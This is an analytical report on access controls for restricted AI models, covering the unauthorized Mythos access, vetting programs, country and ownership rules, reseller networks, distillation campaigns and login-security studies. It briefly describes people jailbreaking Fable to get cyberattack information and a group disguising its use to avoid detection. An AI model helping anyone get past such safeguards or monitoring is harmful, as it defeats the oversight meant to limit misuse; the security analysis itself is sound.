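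Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes much of Bloomberg's account of the group that gained access. The group used a channel on the chat service Discord to look for information about unreleased models. One person had permission to use some Anthropic models and related software through contract work evaluating the company's models. A data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, had revealed the format Anthropic used for other models' online locations, and the group used it to guess where Mythos was. Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with the model and avoided asking it about security. The group had Mythos build simple websites instead, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The group could supposedly use other unreleased Anthropic models too.

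Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's environment, and that it had no evidence the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. It didn't confirm the guessed address, the contractor's role or the access to other models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, cites Bloomberg as saying that the group still had access. Anthropic's wording suggests it learned of the problem from reporters, two weeks after the unauthorized access began. The company doesn't appear to have published its findings, so many of the details still depend on one anonymous source.

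If Bloomberg's account is right, some context signals would have looked normal and others could have exposed the group.

| Signal | What it would probably have shown |
|---|---|
| Login | Normal, because the contractor had genuine credentials |
| Permission for this model | A refusal, if Anthropic had kept a separate list of people allowed to use Mythos |
| Assigned task | A mismatch, if the contractor had no job involving Mythos |
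| Device | A mismatch for the rest of the group, if the vendor allowed only managed computers |
| Network | Normal, if the requests came through the vendor's systems |
| Time | Normal, since evaluators might well start work on launch day |
| Prompts | Normal, since evaluators try models on all sorts of tasks |

Permission for the specific model is the most important of these. Under default deny, someone who guessed the model's address couldn't have used it without that permission. Permission to evaluate older models shouldn't have extended to Mythos. A hard-to-guess address would have been a poor substitute for a permission rule, because anyone who learns the format can work out the next address.

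The prompts are harder to judge. Glasswing partners had Mythos for security work, so someone using it at one of them to build simple websites might have stood out. In an evaluator's environment, the same activity would have looked like an ordinary test. A monitor that searched for dangerous security questions would have found nothing in either place.

### Taking access back

Anthropic could close the group's account once it knew which one the group was using. A developer can withdraw an endpoint from every customer just as quickly, as Anthropic did in June. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic said the order was so broad that it had to switch off both models for everyone. A source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes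 to pull its newest model.

The order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The dispute exposed a risk in offering one model under two names, because anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards gains, without vetting, some of the abilities that Mythos users have to apply for.

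Switching off an endpoint also cuts off the people it was meant to help. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, more than a hundred technology and security executives complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some US organizations with the government's approval.

A developer that hands over a model's weights cannot cut off access later, and a single recipient can make them public. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on a public forum. Meta could still reject new applicants, but it could not delete the copies. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer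 with early access had leaked it.

### Who gets left out

Every vetting program turns away some honest people. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work, and describes a program for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. A biologist who doesn't work at one of these institutions may have no way to get access.

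Some users can't get access because of the software they use. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, someone doing defensive work asked how to join and was told that individual plans weren't eligible. This is one exchange, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Anthropic itself accepts individual applications, but only for the lower level of access.

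The best remedy is probably a more accurate filter, because people who never get blocked don't need to apply for anything. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's new security safeguards interrupt an average Claude Code session about 60% less often than Fable 5's did. Part of that reduction came from allowing an entire category of work, searching for vulnerabilities. This change helps everyone, but it also gives attackers something they didn't have before.

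The programs also favor large companies. The first participants named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, along with several big security firms. Starting with these companies can be justified because millions of people depend on their systems and they can afford good security for their own accounts. But they also have the least trouble hiring experts, and organizations that find it harder, such as small hospitals, have to wait for access.

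To help smaller teams, OpenAI has committed $10 million in credits for using its models, and Anthropic has announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Credits help a volunteer who can't afford the model, but the volunteer still needs approval, and OpenAI's Red tier isn't open to individual applicants. Public bodies may also have to wait. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that the unauthorized users had Mythos before the US government's cybersecurity agency did.

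Collecting identity documents also creates a risk of theft. OpenAI verifies applicants through Persona, and Anthropic has begun asking some users for government ID. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic remains the "data controller", the party that decides how the data is used and stored. This makes Anthropic responsible for the data but doesn't prevent theft. Stolen passports would help anyone who wanted to impersonate security researchers, and the Mercor breach shows that AI companies' suppliers do lose data.

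Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's program to the identity checks that banks must make before they open an account. Developers are unlikely to give up these checks, because if accounts were anonymous, someone banned for misuse could return the same day under another name. Developers could reduce the danger of storing identity documents by deleting them and keeping only the result of each check, although that would make a disputed decision harder to review.

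### The people behind each approval

When a developer approves an organization, it can give many people access to the model. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos through the approved companies and that a leak "was bound to happen".

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose 50 organizations each give access to 50 people, and each person independently has a 0.1% chance of sharing or misusing it in a year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

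1 − 0.999^2,500 ≈ 92%

If each organization limits access to 10 people, the figure falls to 39%. The probabilities are invented, but they show why the number of people with access can matter as much as the choice of organizations. OpenAI and Anthropic both let administrators restrict access to particular staff. An administrator who saves time by giving the whole department access undoes much of the benefit, and the developer might not find out.

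According to Bloomberg, the access in the Mythos incident came from a contractor who evaluated models for Anthropic, so even very careful partners wouldn't have prevented it. When a developer counts the people who can use a restricted model, it has to include its suppliers' staff, who may have had access before the first customer applied.

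## Can location and ownership rules keep excluded users out?

Developers vet the users of their most dangerous models. Nearly anyone with an email address and a payment card can use the others, but OpenAI and Anthropic still turn some customers away because of where they are or, in Anthropic's case, who owns them.

A rule such as "no access from China" could refer to any of four facts:

- the country a connection appears to come from, judging by its IP address;
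- the country the user is actually in;
- the country where the customer is registered as a company;
- the country of the customer's owner.

Location and ownership rules lead to the same result for most customers, but not for some large ones. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supply AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, which draws on a Financial Times investigation, explains that the sales are legal because US export controls apply to named entities and named places, and Singapore isn't restricted.

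Suppose an engineer at one of these subsidiaries visits Shanghai for a week and works through the office network in Singapore.

| Test | Country | Result under "no access from China" |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent origin of the connection | Singapore | Allow |
| User's location | China | Refuse |
| Customer's registration | Singapore | Allow |
| Customer's owner | China | Refuse |

Many companies route traveling staff through an office network for security, so the engineer needn't be hiding anything. A developer that checks only the connection and the registration wouldn't know about the trip.

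### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, and mainland China is not on it. Anyone who uses the service in an unlisted place, or offers it to people there, risks losing their account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* adds that the company blocks customers who pay with a method from an unsupported country.

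OpenAI doesn't apply a general ownership test. It told the Financial Times, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," and it accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. But it became stricter in particular cases in 2026. In June, it suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of using its models' answers to train a rival, a practice its *Europe Terms of Use* forbid. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, OpenAI disclosed the suspension only after the Financial Times contacted it. The same month, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in the United States.

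In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional ban to organizations controlled from an excluded region, wherever they operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). This includes any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that foreign subsidiaries also have trouble resisting this pressure.

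The word "indirectly" leaves some room for dispute. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Dutch holding company, which owns 60% of a German manufacturer:

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36%

The Chinese company's share of the manufacturer is well under half, but it can outvote the other owners at each step. Anthropic's broader wording about control would probably exclude the manufacturer anyway. Detecting that control is harder, because the manufacturer's account would show a German address and a German bank. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how it would check who owns a customer.

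### Resellers and borrowed identities

A company may leave a published rule unenforced for some time. Until 2024, many Chinese startups built products on OpenAI's API even though ChatGPT wasn't available in mainland China. ThePrint carried a report that OpenAI had emailed Chinese users to warn that, from July 9, 2024, it would take further steps to block them.

Much of the traffic now goes through resellers, sometimes called transfer stations, which hold accounts in permitted countries and sell access to people elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it.

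These accounts defeat several tests at once. Some are registered to invented customers. Others use API keys stolen from real companies, so the developer's records about the customer are accurate but somebody else is sending the requests. Ownership records can also be misleading. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese AI company MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. The shell company sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic believes its purpose was to collect the conversations.

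A reseller also makes it hard to tell who is behind an account. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so any context signal Anthropic collected about the user would have described the reseller. Together, the customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used Claude for about an hour to draft a grant application for virus research at a laboratory with state ties.

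Some excluded users may be using a model without knowing it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese AI companies, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. One request came from someone Anthropic believes is likely affiliated with the Chinese military, who was analyzing camera footage of a person under surveillance. Another came from an IT worker handling data from an agency of Russia's defense ministry. Both apparently thought they were using a Chinese model.

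### Copying a model through its answers

The largest known evasion campaigns were for distillation, training one model on another model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic objects when a rival distills Anthropic's models covertly, on a huge scale and without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. By September, Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven companies and given totals for five of them.

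| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 on the busiest days |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

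Anthropic had earlier told US senators that Alibaba was behind nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026) dates those exchanges to April 22 through June 5, which overlaps with the period in the table, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

The five totals add up to about 190 million, roughly twelve times February's figure. The two reports cover different periods, and Anthropic had improved its detection in between, so the difference doesn't show that distillation rose twelvefold.

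Volume alone doesn't always give an account away. On its busiest days, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges through its 3,500 accounts, or more than 850 per account. Moonshot was much less conspicuous. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through its network:

300,000 ÷ 5,380 accounts ÷ 10 days ≈ 6 requests per account per day

A student revising for an exam might send more than that. The pattern appears only when someone compares the accounts with one another.

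Two of the seven companies aren't in the table: MiniMax, which had a shell company, and SenseTime, which bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. SenseTime also used Claude itself to write its distillation software, so Anthropic can ban its accounts, but no rule at Anthropic's endpoint can stop a vendor from selling transcripts it already has.

### How strong is the attribution?

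Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, the servers involved and request metadata (information about a request other than its text). It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity was consistent with its published product plans, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

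This evidence is fairly detailed, but outsiders can't inspect most of it, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these companies and has long argued for tighter export controls. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

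OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba, which gives the case against Alibaba some support from a second company. OpenAI reported their activity to the US government, and had written to Congress about Chinese distillation in February. Anthropic notes that Google published a tracker of distillation attempts this year.

The US government has since made the same accusation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July of copying an Anthropic model. In a September advisory, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. One of the six, StepFun, isn't among Anthropic's seven.

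However, the advisory's account of how DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models can't be right. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in early 2025, several months before either of those two models existed. Even so, DeepSeek may well have distilled American models, as the agencies and both American companies believe. But the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' own records, in which case the advisory is weaker confirmation than it seems.

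### The users nobody counts

Each fraudulent account that Anthropic finds proves that its rules didn't keep everyone out, but it doesn't show how many people they did keep out, because someone who gives up leaves no account to find. Suppose 1,000 organizations in excluded countries want Claude, 900 give up, and Anthropic catches 20 of the remaining 100. If only 110 had wanted it and 10 had given up, Anthropic might still catch 20 of the remaining 100. Anthropic would report the same number in both cases, even though the rules stopped 90% of organizations in the first and about 9% in the second.

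Lost revenue roughly indicates how much the rules affect companies that follow them. An Anthropic executive put the cost of the ownership rule in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). If that was about right, the rule ended a lot of use by customers who had been buying openly, though some of them may have come back through resellers. The customers who obeyed were presumably not the ones Anthropic worried about most.

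A suspicious account doesn't always mean the country rules failed. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), though the same person had also asked it to edit reports on other covert operations. If this person was in a supported country at the time, OpenAI's location rule would have worked as written.

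Location checks probably work best against casual users. A student in Shanghai who meets a blocked page and a rejected payment card can easily switch to a Chinese chatbot. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that some people in China reach ChatGPT or Claude through VPNs, but also that the lack of American products has spurred the growth of Chinese ones. When the student switches, the risk of misuse falls very little, since most students were never going to misuse the model, and a competitor gains a customer.

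A well-funded organization can treat bans as a business expense. If replacing a banned account cost $20, an illustrative figure, replacing all 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's letter to the senators would cost $500,000, which is very little for a company the size of Alibaba. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Even blocking most of a campaign may not be enough, because Anthropic's research found that distillation can bring large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

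Other controls seem to have had more effect on such organizations. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Fable, then gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. Anthropic has also detected no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only vetted customers can use, though it may have missed some.

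The three agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, so that the stolen data is less useful. This could work against a company that isn't deterred by bans. It would also be bad for an honest customer whom the developer suspected by mistake. Unlike a banned customer, who knows to complain, this customer might rely on slightly worse answers for months.

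### Who else gets shut out

Location rules most obviously hurt customers who travel. OpenAI warns that customers may have trouble logging in from an unsupported country, and that the error can persist after they get home. It suggests clearing the browser's stored data or trying another browser. Customers who still can't log in have to ask the support team to cancel their subscription.

An emigrant may live in a permitted country but hold identity documents from an excluded one. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected OpenAI to ask developers for photo ID from "permitted countries". In *Organization Verification Policy*, an OpenAI forum thread about whether Russian IDs would qualify, the best answer from another user was that the system has a category for Russian internal passports. A Russian programmer living in Berlin would need a clearer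 answer before building a business on the API.

A developer's country list can also lag behind the law. In another forum post, *Request to Review and Enable OpenAI Services Access for Users in Syria*, a user pointed out that the United States had announced the end of its trade embargo on Syria in December 2025, and asked OpenAI to open its services there.

Anthropic's ownership rule burdens lawful subsidiaries most. The German manufacturer in the earlier example might have German managers and staff and no connection with any army, but it would lose access to Claude because of a shareholder two steps up its ownership chain. Large multinationals have to plan for such rules in both directions. The law firm Baker McKenzie suggests they consider separating their Chinese and American systems and keeping an open-weight model, which they can run themselves, as a fallback.

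Anthropic's country rules also exclude ordinary scientists. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects. Most were civilian science, although some could also have had harmful uses. The rules exclude all of them, which is easier to defend for the few dangerous projects than for the rest.

A rule causes much more disruption when a government bases it on something the developer can't check. The US order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026 depended on citizenship, which none of the four tests establishes. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Open Magazine's *Uncle Sam Says No*. eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it could not reliably comply.

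## How much do these controls reduce misuse and leakage?

The best measurements of access control come from ordinary logins. Large technology companies handle enough logins to compare accounts with and without a safeguard, and account takeovers happen often enough to be counted.

The quality of the evidence depends on the type of failure. Researchers have measured in real use how well some controls stop outsiders from using stolen credentials. The evidence on authorized users who behave badly consists mostly of incidents, and the evidence on permitted model answers that reveal too much comes mostly from laboratory tests.

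### A second factor at login

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer, Burt and colleagues estimated how much a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, reduces account takeovers. The researchers, all at Microsoft, studied workplace accounts between April and September 2022 in the login service now called Entra.

Microsoft can't inspect every account by hand, so specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity. They confirmed 1,525 takeovers of accounts with a second factor and 15,195 of accounts without one. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate what share of the total these cases represented. They estimated that thieves had taken over about 59,000 accounts with a second factor (0.0079% of such accounts) and 7.1 million without one (1.0071%).

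1 − 0.0079 ÷ 1.0071 ≈ 99.2% lower risk

Accounts without a second factor were about 127 times as likely to be taken over as accounts with one. The second factor wasn't assigned at random, and a company that requires one probably also trains its staff and installs updates, which would make its accounts safer anyway. But those habits would not easily explain such a large gap. If they accounted for a fivefold difference, the second factor would still account for a 25-fold difference, or a 96% reduction in takeovers.

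A harder problem is that the specialists could count only the takeovers they recognized. A thief who steals a session token after login can look much like the real user. Stealing tokens is one of the main ways around a second factor, so the study may have missed more takeovers in the protected group than in the unprotected one.

The researchers also looked at accounts whose passwords had leaked. Attackers had tried the leaked passwords on 7,861 accounts with a second factor, which stopped 98.6% of those attacks. Text-message codes failed 1.66% of the time, compared with just under 1% for Microsoft's own app. Microsoft sells the protection it was evaluating, but Google had earlier found broadly similar results with its own accounts.

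### Extra checks for unusual logins

Google's study is closer to contextual access control because the extra check appears only when a login looks suspicious. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 350,000 attempts to break into Google accounts, mostly from early 2018. Google responded to each attempt with a challenge, such as asking the user to approve the login on a registered phone. The table shows how often each type of challenge kept the attacker out.

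| Challenge | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the login on a registered phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Enter a code from a text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Enter a code from a backup email account | 100% | 92% | Too few cases |
| Give the phone number on the account | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Say where the last login took place | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |

The last two challenges failed against phishing because a fake website can ask for the same facts. Some figures come from small samples, and the 50% figure has a margin of error of 20 percentage points.

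All the phishing challenges in the study followed a login from a country new to the account. Location therefore seems more useful for deciding when to ask for further proof than for blocking access. An excluded user can get around a country rule by renting a server elsewhere. But a phisher has to know which country the victim normally logs in from, and may still look suspicious because of an unfamiliar device.

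The percentages probably overstate slightly how well the challenges work. Some bots may have been checking only whether a password worked, and the study counts them as stopped when they ignored the challenge. Targeted attackers also tried repeatedly, facing up to nine challenges before they succeeded. An attacker with an independent 10% chance of passing each phone prompt would have a 61% chance of getting in within nine attempts. Physical security keys stopped every attack in the study that involved one, but only two of those attacks were targeted.

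Google also measured how the checks affected legitimate users. Of people challenged when they logged in from an unfamiliar device and network, only 48% succeeded in that session, although 97% got into their account within a week. A few of the failures may have been hijackers, but an unexpected check can leave people without access for days. People who expected a check, because they had chosen to use a second factor for every login, did much better. On familiar devices or networks, 88% of them got in during the same session, about the same as with a password alone.

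### How far the login studies apply to models

These results should apply well to staff who reach a company's model through an ordinary workplace login, because a thief faces the same login page whether they want the company's email or its model.

These results apply less well to an AI developer's most valuable systems. Microsoft's 99.2% is an average over more than a billion accounts, most of which probably face bots and bulk phishing. Someone trying to steal a model's weights will behave more like Google's targeted attackers, who got past phone prompts 10% of the time and text-message codes 24% of the time. Both studies also predate the fake helpdesk calls that Microsoft described in 2026, so they need to be repeated with current attacks.

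Neither study covers programs that authenticate with API keys. Both count account takeovers, which are only a rough guide to misuse because a thief may want anything from free homework answers to help with a cyberattack.

Stolen passwords are also only part of the problem. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with software flaws, and Underhill's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that 13% began with abused credentials. A perfect login system would therefore have blocked the initial entry in about one breach in eight. That share may be low partly because many companies already use a second factor, and it excludes attackers who get in through a flaw and steal credentials afterward.

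### Keys left in public code

The best counts of stolen or exposed model access concern API keys. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that the company found 1,275,105 secrets for AI services, such as API keys, in public code on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. These included 113,000 keys for the Chinese company DeepSeek. The number of public commits (saved changes to code) also rose, by 43% to 1.94 billion.

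1.81 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 1.27

The number of leaked AI secrets per commit therefore rose by about 27%. More programmers were probably using AI services and had keys to leak, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that they became more careless.

GitGuardian's count of leaked keys doesn't measure stolen access, because it doesn't include how many keys still worked, what they could reach or whether anyone used them. The company sells software that finds leaked secrets, so it benefits from a high count, but outsiders can check part of the count by searching the same public code.

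Leaked keys often stay usable for a long time. According to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), Verizon found that companies took a median of 94 days to deal with secrets discovered in a GitHub repository. xAI's exposed key, which still worked after 59 days, was fairly typical. If every key expired after 30 days, a 94-day leak would last less than a third as long. The number of thefts might fall by much less, because a thief who searches GitHub constantly can find a key the day it leaks.

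Some thieves use and resell this access. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of collecting customers' exposed credentials from public sources and using them to get into AI services. Microsoft alleged that the group then altered what the services would do and sold access to others, with instructions for making harmful content such as fake sexual images of celebrities.

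If the customers' keys had worked only from their own networks, a stolen key alone wouldn't have been enough to gain access. This follows from how the control works, but we can't infer from it how many such thefts the control would prevent across all customers. Some customers would leave the restriction off because their programs run in many places, and some thieves would break into the network as well.

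### Removing direct access to live systems

A second factor at login won't stop an authorized user, who doesn't need to steal a credential. The closest thing to a field measurement of controls on authorized users is an estimate that two Google engineers presented at a conference. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes a rule that nobody at Google may change a live system by hand. Changes must come from automated software, pass a software check first, or go through an emergency procedure that leaves a record. Some actions also need a colleague's approval.

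Google's engineers reviewed a sample of reports written after outages and estimated that the rule could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages they considered relevant. Czapiński and Wolafka say the savings were much larger than the cost of introducing the system, but give neither figure.

The 13% is a judgment made with hindsight. Someone who already knows that a typing error shut down the wrong servers can easily imagine a check that would have caught it, but may overlook how a busy engineer would have bypassed the check or how it would have caused delays during another outage. Google also made the judgment itself and didn't compare teams that had the rule with similar teams that didn't.

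The result applies best to changes in a model that is already serving customers. The employee who rewrote Grok's system prompt made the kind of change that Google's rule is meant to hold back. The result applies much less to theft. Outages are obvious, so people investigate their causes, but a successful theft may never be discovered.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* found that companies took an average of 194 days to identify a breach by a malicious insider. Copying a terabyte of weights at 1 megabit a second takes 93 days, so an AI developer that limited outgoing data to that rate but noticed theft no faster than these companies would discover it about three months after the copying finished. A developer that watches its outgoing traffic closely should notice much sooner, but outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

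For most controls on authorized users, there is no figure even as good as Google's 13%. The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview, for example, doesn't show how many people the vetting program kept out. A developer that requires multi-party approval can count the requests that colleagues refused, but not the thefts that the requirement deterred.

Controls on an approved model may also push some misuse to unapproved ones. Verizon reports that employees' use of unapproved AI tripled to 45%. *Policy without control* (Emerging Europe, 2026) reports that 43% of breached organizations in IBM's 2026 study reported a security incident involving unapproved AI, up from 20% the year before. IBM studies a different set of organizations each year, so part of that rise may come from the change of sample. Neither figure shows whether stricter rules on approved models caused any of the increase.

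### IBM's 97%

IBM (2025) reported that 97% of organizations with a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper AI access controls, which appears to show that such controls prevent nearly every AI breach.

Of the 600 organizations in the study, 13%, or about 78, reported such a breach. About 76 of those lacked the controls and two had them. Another 8% didn't know whether anyone had breached their AI systems. IBM didn't choose the 600 at random, and it says in its report that margins of error can't be applied to the results.

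The 97% can't show what the controls do without a comparison. If nearly every company lacked them, then nearly every breached company would lack them too, even if they had no effect. Statisticians compare the two groups with an odds ratio. Here it divides the odds of lacking controls among organizations with an AI breach by the same odds among organizations without one. A result of 1 means no association. If 90% of the organizations without an AI breach also lacked controls:

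(97 ÷ 3) ÷ (90 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6

If 97% of them did:

(97 ÷ 3) ÷ (97 ÷ 3) = 1

The headline is consistent with both results, though the first would suggest that controls may help a good deal and the second that they make no difference. Even the 3.6 would be fragile, because it depends on about two organizations that said they had proper controls. If two more had said so, it would fall to about 2.

The 2026 edition allows a rough comparison. It covers 602 organizations, of which 21% had a security incident involving an AI model or application. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) says that 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls, but that 40% of all the organizations reported using access controls on AI models and data. If both figures referred to the same controls, the numbers would look like this:

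| | Lacked controls | Had controls |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related incident | 116 | 10 |
| No known AI-related incident | 245 | 231 |

(116 ÷ 10) ÷ (245 ÷ 231) ≈ 11

An odds ratio of 11 looks impressive, and it suggests that lacking controls isn't nearly universal. Security Today's *India records highest average cost of a data breach* (2025) supports this with a figure from the 2025 study, reporting that 37% of the organizations in India had AI access controls.

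But the two 2026 figures come from differently worded statements. A company can use access controls without considering them "proper", and a recent breach is a good reason not to. The wording alone could produce the whole gap if 40% of the affected organizations had some controls, the same share as in the whole study, but most of that 40% no longer called them proper.

The two groups also differ in other ways. An organization that uses AI heavily has more systems for an attacker to breach and may be more likely to have controls, which would make the controls look less useful than they are. An organization with good controls may also have a better security team, which would make the controls look more useful than they are. All 602 organizations had suffered a data breach of some kind, so the study leaves out companies that avoided breaches.

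IBM (2026) found that the two most common causes of the incidents in 2026 were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%). Access rules can help with both, but rules at the model's own endpoint won't fix a plug-in that already has too many permissions.

IBM also found that breaches cost about $226,000 less on average at organizations with identity and access management systems, which handle logins and permissions. IBM sells such systems, and this finding, too, is only an association. It also doesn't show whether these organizations had fewer breaches.

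### Answers that reveal too much

Experiments on models trained to refuse questions based on the user's role have measured how often the models answer forbidden questions written by researchers, but not how often employees ask such questions at work. If a model leaks on 5% of forbidden questions, a company should expect one leak every two years if its staff ask ten such questions a year, and 500 leaks a year if they ask 10,000.

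Of the roughly 78 organizations with an AI breach in IBM's 2025 report, about 19 (24%) reported "model inversion", in which an attacker uses a model's answers to work out what was in its training data. About 13 (17%) reported prompt injection, in which planted text changes what the model does. These figures are only a rough guide to leakage, because prompt injection doesn't always reveal anything and companies will miss many disclosures. A log of permitted questions and fluent answers looks normal. The companies that distilled Claude were hard to detect for the same reason, since they used ordinary-looking accounts.

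Some controls don't need a field trial to show that they do their basic job. With permission-filtered retrieval, for example, a model can't quote a file it never receives. For controls like this, it would be more useful to measure how many files have the wrong permissions and how much useful material the filter withholds from people entitled to it. A company could learn a lot by checking 500 randomly chosen files by hand.

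### A better test

A company or AI provider could measure the effect of a control by introducing it in stages and choosing the order at random. Suppose a provider with 10,000 business customers wants to know whether restricting each API key to the customer's own network reduces the use of stolen keys. It randomly divides the customers into four groups and turns on the restriction for one group each quarter, so every customer has it by the end of the year.

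Suppose also that 1% of customers normally suffer such a theft each year, or 0.25% each quarter, and that the restriction halves the rate. Only the first three quarters allow a comparison, because every customer has the restriction in the fourth.

| Quarter | Customers with the restriction | Expected thefts | Customers without it | Expected thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,500 | 3 | 7,500 | 19 |
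| Second | 5,000 | 6 | 5,000 | 13 |
| Third | 7,500 | 9 | 2,500 | 6 |
| Total customer-quarters | 15,000 | About 19 | 15,000 | About 38 |

A difference of that size would probably not be due to chance. But if the restriction reduced thefts by only a fifth, even this trial could easily miss the effect. A single company with 30 teams cannot measure rare thefts this way. It could instead have testers attack each team's systems before and after the change, since successful test attacks are much more common than real thefts.

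Comparing customers within the same quarter matters because attacks change over time. If the provider compared this year with last year, a new criminal group could make a good control look useless. The order in which customers join also has to be random, because if they could choose, the most careful ones would probably go first. Microsoft's login study has this weakness.

The provider would have to look equally hard for thefts among customers with the network restriction and those without it. The restriction creates a record each time it blocks a stranger, so customers who have it will notice more attempts. Investigators should count only successful thefts, preferably without knowing which group a customer is in. They should also check whether thieves are moving on to unprotected customers. If thefts among those customers rise as the restriction spreads, some of its apparent benefit is harm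 shifted from one customer to another.

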